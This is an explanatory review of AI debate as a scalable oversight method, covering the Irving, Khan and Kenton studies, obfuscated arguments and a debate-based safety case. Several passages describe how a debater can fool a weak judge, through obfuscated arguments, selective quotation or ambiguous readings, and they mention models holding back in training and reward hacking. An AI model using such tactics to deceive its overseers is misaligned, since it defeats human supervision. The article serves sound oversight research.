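# Does AI debate work as a way to supervise stronger models? Khan et al., Kenton et al. and the tests that followed

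## The debate proposal and the first tests, 2018 to 2023

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer unaided. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Debate is one of several approaches to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a more capable AI.

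Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A person who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a simulated robot has done one, but a person reading a long proof or a large piece of software may miss a flaw, and training then rewards work that only looks right. In debate, a second model earns its reward by finding the flaw and showing it to the judge.

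### How a debate is meant to work

Both models see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

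"AI safety via debate" illustrates the proposal with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. The judge doesn't know whether there is a better choice, but Bob then suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, and the judge then has to settle only the last point. The debate doesn't cover other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

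The full case for any answer is a tree containing every argument, reply and reply to a reply. A debate follows only one branch, but strong opponents should steer towards the branch where the other side is weakest, so the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go who cannot evaluate the moves in a game between two professionals can still count the score, and the winner is probably the better player.

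The mathematical analogy comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, if given one solution to check. By watching two perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

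Whether real debaters and judges come close to this has to be tested. Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough, so Irving and colleagues began with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to identify a digit from a few of its lit pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image each committed to a label, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7% when the liar did not have to name a label in advance and won if the judge made any mistake.

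The players in this experiment were a search algorithm with full access to the judge, and they used no language. Their advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters who think better than the judge but had no practical way to arrange that, so they used debaters who know more. Most of the language experiments up to early 2024 did the same, and much of the later disagreement is about how much this substitution matters.

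The proposal is also a way to *train* models. Models debate copies of themselves many times, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, and the hope is that both sides become more honest. After training, a model can answer users directly, without a debate. Most experiments use a cheaper, *inference-only* setup, in which researchers prompt an existing model to argue a side but never train it on the result. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) got mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they point out that the theory gives guarantees only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts. An inference-only test can show whether those verdicts would make a decent reward at the start of training, but not what the models would learn from pursuing it.

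### What to compare debate with

Researchers usually measure *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is correct. Interpreting this figure requires a comparison, and the simplest is with the *judge alone*, where the same judge answers the same questions without help from another model.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other common comparison, *consultancy*. A single AI argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the rater faces one persuasive expert who may be lying.

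Because the consultant argues for the right answer on half the questions and the wrong answer on the other half, a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%, no better than tossing a coin, however clever the consultant is. In general, if the judge believes a fraction *a* of the honest consultants and a fraction *b* of the dishonest ones, accuracy is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*), or ½ + ½(*a* − *b*). A judge who believes 90% of the honest consultants and 60% of the dishonest ones scores 65%.

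Such a judge might well have scored more than 65% by ignoring the consultant. So debate may beat consultancy because consultancy made the judge less accurate, and Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. In *open consultancy*, the AI instead argues for the answer it would choose itself. If it chooses correctly nine times in ten, a judge who always believes it scores 90%.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of baseline. In a *hidden-text task*, the debaters see a source text and the judge sees only what they quote from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found large gains from debate in this setting. The judge alone is easy to beat here, since almost any accurate quotation gives the judge new information. In a *closed task*, the judge and the debaters see the same material, so the debaters' only advantage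 is ability. Closed tasks look more like the problem that debate is supposed to solve, where a person may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

### The first tests in language

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with one to three supporting excerpts. Crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could read the story during that time. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story plus the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not improve their results.

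The problem may have been that neither argument rebutted the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added rebuttals, selected the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes. When the judges had little incentive to abstain, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% after reading arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

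These are real null results, but both designs made any benefit from debate hard to detect. The judges could consult the story, so the text wasn't fully hidden from them. The comparison group also had the excerpts the advocates had chosen, and choosing the evidence may be a large part of what a debater contributes. There was also no live exchange in which a judge could question either side.

Michael and colleagues instead used judges who never saw the story. Two debaters who had read it argued in turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could comment, state probabilities and decide when to stop. The participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran the same set-up with GPT-4 as debater and as consultant, always with human judges, and collected 413 sessions in all.

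| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, the ten-point advantage was narrowly significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference. The transcripts partly explain why. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also worse than humans at deceiving judges. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and 87% of the time with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant, which was higher than the 74% they managed when GPT-4 argued for the truth.

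Michael and colleagues read the table as showing that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as the experts become more skilled. Their analysis of mistakes fits that reading. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence, which more skilled debaters should do less often. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and more skilled consultants should be better at withholding it. But the trend has only two points, human and GPT-4, and the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from either human result. The team also added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and the pool of debaters changed over that time. Debate clearly beat the judge alone, as expected, because the judges had not read the stories, which are fiction, and in 91% of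 debates they began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt at training debaters. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning on versions of Claude 2, rewarding each debater according to the judge's confidence in the answer it had argued for. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Debaters became more persuasive with training, as measured by Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. Averaged over debaters of all strengths, accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% with an earlier version of the judge to 77.7% with a later one, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. The gain between versions therefore came from training the judge. Stronger debaters had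 no strong effect on accuracy in either direction.

### Arguments too costly to refute

All these tests used questions that a well-chosen quotation could often settle. The main theoretical objection to debate concerns harder cases. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* after running debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build what they called an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate.

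Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller ones, although nobody has published the factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false, but can't say which without finding out where the factors lie, which is harder than making the false claim. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long. The physics arguments worried them more, because there the honest case was also long and depended on many steps, so each side could say just as plausibly that the other's case must contain a mistake somewhere.

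Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded with new rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true but does not have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim on which the estimator is wrong and say whether the probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge. A prover who has hidden an error so well that she cannot find it herself cannot tell which probability is wrong, so on average she gains nothing by lying.

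The result depends on a condition called *stability*: small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If there is no such majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of exposing her by checking one listed paper at random. Now suppose she asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One false entry would overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that an argument is this fragile. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgement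 as a black box, which it can query but knows nothing else about.

A protocol that rejects fragile arguments is safe, but it also rejects some true ones, such as a mathematical proof in which every step has to hold. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. For her, the difficulty had always been how to *accept* honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can safely reject both. Irving agreed that the problem remains open in practice, and added that the experiments since 2018 had been too underpowered to detect it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but nobody knows how often that is the case for questions people care about.

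In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and theirs concerns an AI doing research inside an AI company. It requires a debate protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win. The human judgements at the end of each debate must be right often enough, without systematic bias. The developer also needs evidence that the models are not holding back in training, for example by avoiding a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Training must continue while the system is in use, and the system must work in a setting where a few errors cannot do great harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they know of no robust way to show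 that models are not holding back.

### Four tests of whether debate is viable

Experiments cannot settle all of those conditions, but they can answer four narrower questions.

1. **Does debate beat consultancy?** If not, the opponent adds nothing to a single persuasive expert. Given the 50% arithmetic, this is the easiest test to pass.
2. **Does debate beat the judge alone?** A supervisor who does as well without the debaters has no reason to listen to them. The test is most informative on closed tasks.
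3. **Does judge accuracy rise as the debaters grow stronger?** Debate is meant for models more capable than today's, so a method that helps now and fades as models improve would be of little use.
4. **Do the gains survive training?** Once the verdict is the reward, models may turn to *reward hacking*, which here means learning to win the judge's approval without arguing any more truthfully.

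## Khan et al., February 2024: large gains when the judge cannot see the text

Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate with GPT-4 as the debater. In February 2024 Khan and colleagues reported a large benefit, using a newer model, better prompts and the same kind of hidden-text task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* won a Best Paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Its title goes further than claiming that debate helps, and says that making the debaters better at winning also makes the judge more accurate.

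### The set-up

The questions came from QuALITY, where written arguments had not helped human judges who could consult the story. Khan and colleagues wanted hard questions with clear answers, so they kept only those that every annotator with unlimited reading time answered correctly but fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds did. Each debate used two of the four original options, the right answer and the wrong one that annotators considered most tempting.

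Each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time, so each could reply only to what the other had written in earlier rounds. Their prompts were identical except for the assigned answer, and they were prompted to make a case in the first round, attack the opponent's in the second and defend their own in the third. Each argument could be up to 150 words, and consultants had three turns of up to 300 words, so both formats had a maximum of 900. Without these limits, debate might have won by giving the judge more to read, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

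A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so a program checked them. It marked a quotation as verified if the words matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, but debaters could still mislead by quoting selectively.

One debate from the human trials shows how an opponent can deal with that. The question is what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. One debater answers that she goes prospecting for uranium with her friend Eddie, finds none and has lunch. The other answers that Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike, and quotes him explaining them. The quotation is genuine, but the first debater points out that Eddie gives the explanation over dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him for it. A judge who had heard only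 the second debater would have had little reason to doubt that answer.

The main debater was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, strengthened by *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N versions of its next argument and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. N was 16, and the second model was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo that, like the judge, had not seen the story. It read each version next to a stock reply from an imaginary opponent, estimated the probability that the debater's answer was right, and chose the version with the highest estimate. Dan Valentine, a co-author, considers this a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, although real training could strengthen the debaters much more.

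Khan and colleagues used both models and people as judges. The model judges tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page, so they judged every debate twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. The team recruited 30 people as human judges, gave them a week of practice on easier questions, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and explained their verdicts best. The team avoided selecting on accuracy because debate is meant for questions to which nobody has the answers. In the final test, the 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

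### The results

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | about 92% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy judging alone and its accuracy with access to the story. Debate may have brought human judges closer to the accuracy they would reach with the story. QuALITY's annotators, who could read the stories, scored 89% on its hard questions, though they would probably do better on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected.

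The judge alone is a weak baseline, as in any hidden-text task. The 60% accuracy for humans judging alone also comes from a separate run on 24 other questions, although differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. Consultancy is a fairer comparison because the consultant could quote from the same story. Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models during the exchange (p = 0.048).

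The size of the gain depended on the judge. Valentine described it as massive for GPT-4-Turbo, slight for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and not clearly present for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate beat consultancy for every model judge, but stronger judges gained more from it.

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the accuracy of human judges and slightly lowered that of model judges. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly worse after the second.

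These findings don't fit well with the theory that debate helps the judge mainly through rebuttals. In the first round, neither debater has seen the other's argument. If a model judge is already about as accurate after that round as after later ones, much of the benefit must come from seeing two opposing selections of evidence. Another experiment supports this. GPT-4-Turbo became more accurate when Khan and colleagues showed it only the quotations, and less accurate when they showed it only the arguments, because without quotations a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They kept both in the main experiment because people find bare quotations hard to follow and real debates would include arguments.

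Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and an error could have several causes. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26% it had not properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

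Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were likely to be right. In debates where judges did not question the debaters, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and kept 65% of the questions. This would be useful to a developer who needs reliable labels and can do without labels for some questions.

### Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

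If most errors come from weak arguments on the correct side, better debaters should reduce them. But better debaters are also better liars, so the outcome depends on which side improves more. To measure this, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the formula predicts that the first will win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. For a larger gap, take GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, which had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, which had −60. The difference is about 200 points, so the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 is about 0.76. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore win 76% of the time. (That this is also the accuracy figure in the table is a coincidence.)

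Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers, so neither gained from having the easier side. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers. A developer could therefore select or train debaters for persuasiveness on questions that no human can answer, but this risks making them better at deceiving the judge.

The team tested this with a tournament of 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, using different values of N. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading a critique. Each debater met four opponents of similar strength on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to give every debater two further ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right,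 and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

When two copies of the same model debate each other, their general skill cancels out, so only the advantage of having the right answer determines how accurate the judge will be. If a weak debater's two ratings are 50 points apart, the formula predicts that the copy with the right answer will win, and the judge will therefore be right, 57% of the time. If a strong debater's ratings are 200 points apart, the figure is 76%. Khan and colleagues checked the prediction by having each of the 20 debaters argue against itself on 400 new questions, and judge accuracy did rise with the debater's overall rating.

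Khan et al. did not establish why the advantage grows. A likely reason is that a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, and a debater that searches harder is more likely to find it. Debaters that used best-of-N or critiques quoted more verified passages than the same models without them.

The trend also held when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, even though the arguments had been selected to persuade GPT-4-Turbo. But the underlying model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, so part of the trend may reflect general ability, such as GPT-4-Turbo reading the stories better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also stopped improving beyond N = 16. The evidence from human judges covers only three debaters. GPT-4-Turbo led to higher accuracy than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, but those two produced very similar results despite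 ratings 139 points apart, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo was already convincing when it argued for the right answer, so best-of-N helped little there. It was much less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer, so best-of-N helped more. Accuracy therefore fell towards 50%, which is what a judge who believes every consultant would score. A dishonest debater also becomes more persuasive, but its opponent does too.

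Fleming's small public replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the published code on 40 questions for about $60, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N. The judge believed honest consultants 97.5% of the time and dishonest ones 67.5% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 65%. (Fleming reports 57.5%, an arithmetic slip.) Accuracy was 40% for the judge alone, 82.5% with debate and 85% with the story. With so few questions, the small gap between debate and the story is not meaningful, but the gain over the judge alone is far too large to be chance. The replication does not test the claim about persuasiveness because Fleming used debaters of only one strength.

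### The limits, and the trials that failed

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the setting. Their debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason better, whereas future models may do both. The results also depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell. Other fields would need their own checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics. A stronger model may also know things that it cannot support with any source.

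Another limit is that developers had already trained these models to be helpful and honest. When assigned a wrong answer, the models often conceded, even when explicitly told not to. These concessions make the judge look very accurate but don't show how debate would work with a model that lies willingly. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing tempting wrong answers, but part of the advantage of arguing for the right answer may still come from the models' reluctance to argue for falsehoods.

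Khan et al. chose a hidden-text task after debate had failed on tasks without hidden text. They first had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Debate did worse than simply prompting the model on all but one, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The comparison was demanding because it used the best result from four simple prompting methods. GPT-4 also scored above 70% on these benchmarks without debate, which left limited room for improvement. So the team turned to GPQA, graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case for either answer.

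A third trial was closer to the situation debate is designed for. The weaker Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, with no information hidden from it. It did no better on tasks such as MMLU than it did alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

### The forum exchange

These failures appear only in an appendix. The February abstract mentions neither them nor the dataset, and says that debate "consistently helps" models and humans answer questions. When the team announced the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling untrusted AI models, objected that this was overstated, because reading questions about a hidden passage are a narrow domain and debate had not worked on several others. He thought readers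 should conclude that the team had found a case where debate works, which is a much weaker result than picking an interesting task in advance and finding that debate works on it. He suggested testing debate on physics questions with a clearly weaker judge, and comparing the results with those of the same judge working alone.

Valentine replied for the team and accepted the point about the wording. The July 2024 version of the abstract names QuALITY and says the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters.

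The two also largely agreed about why the closed tasks had failed. Greenblatt thought GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge a debate and GPT-4 was too close to the debaters' level for a benefit to show. Valentine added that a debate transcript mostly adds noise on questions GPT-4 already handles well, and that debaters of the same ability can't add anything useful on those it handles badly. He did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models for them. That is reasonable, but it means that in early 2024 the case for debate between language models rested on a single dataset. Valentine wanted someone to test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy elsewhere, and Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker link.

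Valentine also wanted to see GPT-5, once it existed, debate before a GPT-4 judge that could see everything the debaters saw, on tasks where GPT-5 alone was much better than GPT-4 alone. The debaters would then have something to contribute besides access to a text. If the debates did not make GPT-4 more accurate than it was by itself, he wrote, he would count that as evidence against debate.

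## Kenton et al., July 2024: mixed results when nothing is hidden from the judge

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the kind of closed-task test that Greenblatt and Valentine had asked for. They found that debate again beat consultancy, but on closed tasks it gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering by themselves. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

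### Nine tasks and four judges

The team took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and turned each into a choice between a right and a wrong answer. Three of the tasks were hidden-text tasks: QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer. The five closed tasks were ordinary GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, school maths problems and logic puzzles. The ninth task had college-level questions with images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

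The team had to create some of the wrong answers. For each maths problem, a model wrote 32 short programs, and the team paired one that gave the right result with one that didn't. For the logic puzzles, they took a correct chain of reasoning and reversed statements in it, changing "is" to "is not" or the reverse. A judge can in principle check such a chain line by line, so an opponent who points to the bad line should help.

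In the main experiments, the debaters and consultants were all Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma 7B is a small open model, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so the image task had no weaker judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater wrote four drafts of every argument and submitted the one it rated most persuasive.

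Debaters and consultants were each limited to 150 words per turn, so a debate could give the judge twice as much argument as a consultancy. Khan et al. took care to prevent this. The difference probably mattered little in Kenton et al., because cutting both formats from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

### Results, judge by judge

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. Nobody had shown this for closed tasks before, but it is also the easiest test to pass. The comparison with the judge alone came out differently:

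| Judge | Debate against judge alone, hidden-text tasks | Debate against judge alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

On the image task, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well alone as with debate (p = 0.11). On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when given the article, even Gemma 7B, which was weaker than the two models debating.

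Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, for which debate had "small or no benefit". Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so its closed-task result has little bearing on scalable oversight, and they thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Even the small benefit could be due to chance, because with two independent tests, at least one will fall below p = 0.05 about one time in ten when debate has no effect (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10).

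The explanation for Gemma 7B is plausible. But if some judges are too weak to benefit from debate and others are too strong to need it, debate helps only judges in between, and nobody knows whether people judging much more capable models would fall in that range.

Kenton et al. read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half of them on logic puzzles and half on TruthfulQA questions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In six of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer. In Khan et al.'s human trials, most errors instead involved poor quotations from the honest debater. Better debaters could fix the quotation problem, but they can't do much about a judge who makes a logical error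 even after being shown the flaw.

Most changes to the set-up made no difference. Three rounds were no better than one, and choosing the best of four drafts did not make judges significantly more accurate than using a single draft. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering sometimes lowered its accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then follows its own reasoning and ignores better reasoning in the transcript.

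Kenton's team called the results for rounds and best-of-N mildly negative signs for debate. Debaters rebut each other in later rounds, and best-of-N stands in for training. But the team used a weaker form of best-of-N than Khan and colleagues did, with the debater's own model choosing among only four drafts. Khan and colleagues chose among up to 16 and got the largest gains when the same model chose the drafts and judged the debate.

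### A weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy

To see whether stronger debaters help, the team calculated Elo ratings for five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these debates, which consisted only of opening arguments. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. On hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as in Khan and colleagues' tournament. On closed tasks, the ratings and the resulting accuracy both varied less between debaters. The advantage of arguing for the right answer did not clearly grow with skill.

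Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who already has all the material depends less on what the debaters tell it. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also at least as capable as every debater, which may have hidden an effect. But results were broadly similar with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge, so the judge's capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Later in 2024, participants in MATS and SPAR, two research mentoring programmes, ran a smaller test on school maths problems and posted the results on a forum. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and had seven models argue, one turn each, before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

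But the missing trend is hard to interpret, because the ratings seem to have measured more than debating skill. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and the older one put Llama 2 13B first. GPT-3.5, as a judge, sided most often with itself as a debater. If judges favour models that write like them, a high rating is poor evidence of a good argument. Kenton et al. suspected the same bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest.

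### How far the two papers disagree

Most of the results in Khan et al. and Kenton et al. agree when compared on the same kind of task and against the same baseline, although readers who know only the headlines could think that Khan et al. found that debate works and Kenton et al. found that it doesn't.

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against consultancy | better | better |
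| Debate against judge alone, hidden text | much better | better for three of four judges |
| Debate against judge alone, closed tasks | worse on nine of ten benchmarks with GPT-4 judging GPT-4; no gain with Claude 2 judging GPT-4 | better for one of four judges |
| Effect of more persuasive debaters | clear rise in accuracy | rise on hidden-text tasks, little change on closed tasks |
| Judges | people and models | models only |

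Kenton et al. report as a main result the kind of closed-task failures that Khan et al. put in an appendix. In that appendix, Khan et al. also recommend the same baselines as Kenton et al.: consultancy when the debaters have extra information, and the judge's own accuracy when they are only more capable. Their explanation for the failures, which resembles Kenton et al.'s, is that a judge who can see everything can fall back on its own knowledge and disregard the debate.

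The two papers still differ in their findings and their judges. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was strong on QuALITY alone and weaker across a wider set of text tasks, so it may depend on debaters having a long story to search for quotations. The best results in either paper came from human judges, whom Kenton et al. did not use. Nobody had yet shown whether people would gain more than models from debates on closed tasks.

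### Letting the AI choose its side

In training, a model would normally give the answer it prefers, rather than being assigned a wrong one half the time, and the overseer would have to decide whether to reward it. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined *open consultancy*, an idea from the safety researcher Fabien Roger in which the consultant chooses its answer, and added *open debate*, in which one debater chooses an answer and an opponent has to argue for the other.

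Kenton et al. reused existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept those in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they only had to label the debater whose side matched that answer. The model's direct answers were correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

Out of 100 closed questions, the model picks the right answer on 84 and the wrong one on 16. A judge who always trusts it scores 84% but catches none of the errors. To use invented figures, debate might lead the judge to reject 8 of the 16 wrong picks but also 10 of the 84 right ones. The judge would then score 82% (74 + 8), which is lower than with blind trust, despite catching half the model's errors.

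More generally, if the model picks correctly with probability *p*, and the judge accepts a share *h* of the right picks and rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones, accuracy is *ph* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Debate is more accurate than blind trust only when (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *p*(1 − *h*), which is harder to achieve as *p* rises. If the model were right only 60% of the time and the judge's rates stayed the same, debate would be about 73% accurate, compared with 60% for blind trust.

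Judges did somewhat better with open consultancy when the model had picked the right answer, but much better with debate when it had picked the wrong one. Overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy on hidden-text tasks. On closed and image tasks, the two formats were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

The better format depends on how the verdicts will be used. For answering questions today, it is hard to do better than trusting the stronger model. But if the verdicts serve as a reward in training, a judge who accepts all of the stronger model's errors will reinforce them. Kenton et al. consider noticing those errors perhaps the most important job a weak judge has.

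Those mistakes may also be harder to catch than the ones in ordinary consultancy experiments. Judges were fooled more often when the consultant chose the wrong answer itself than when experimenters assigned it one. Kenton et al. suspect this is because a strong model's own errors fall on harder questions, whereas assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well a judge would catch errors in practice.

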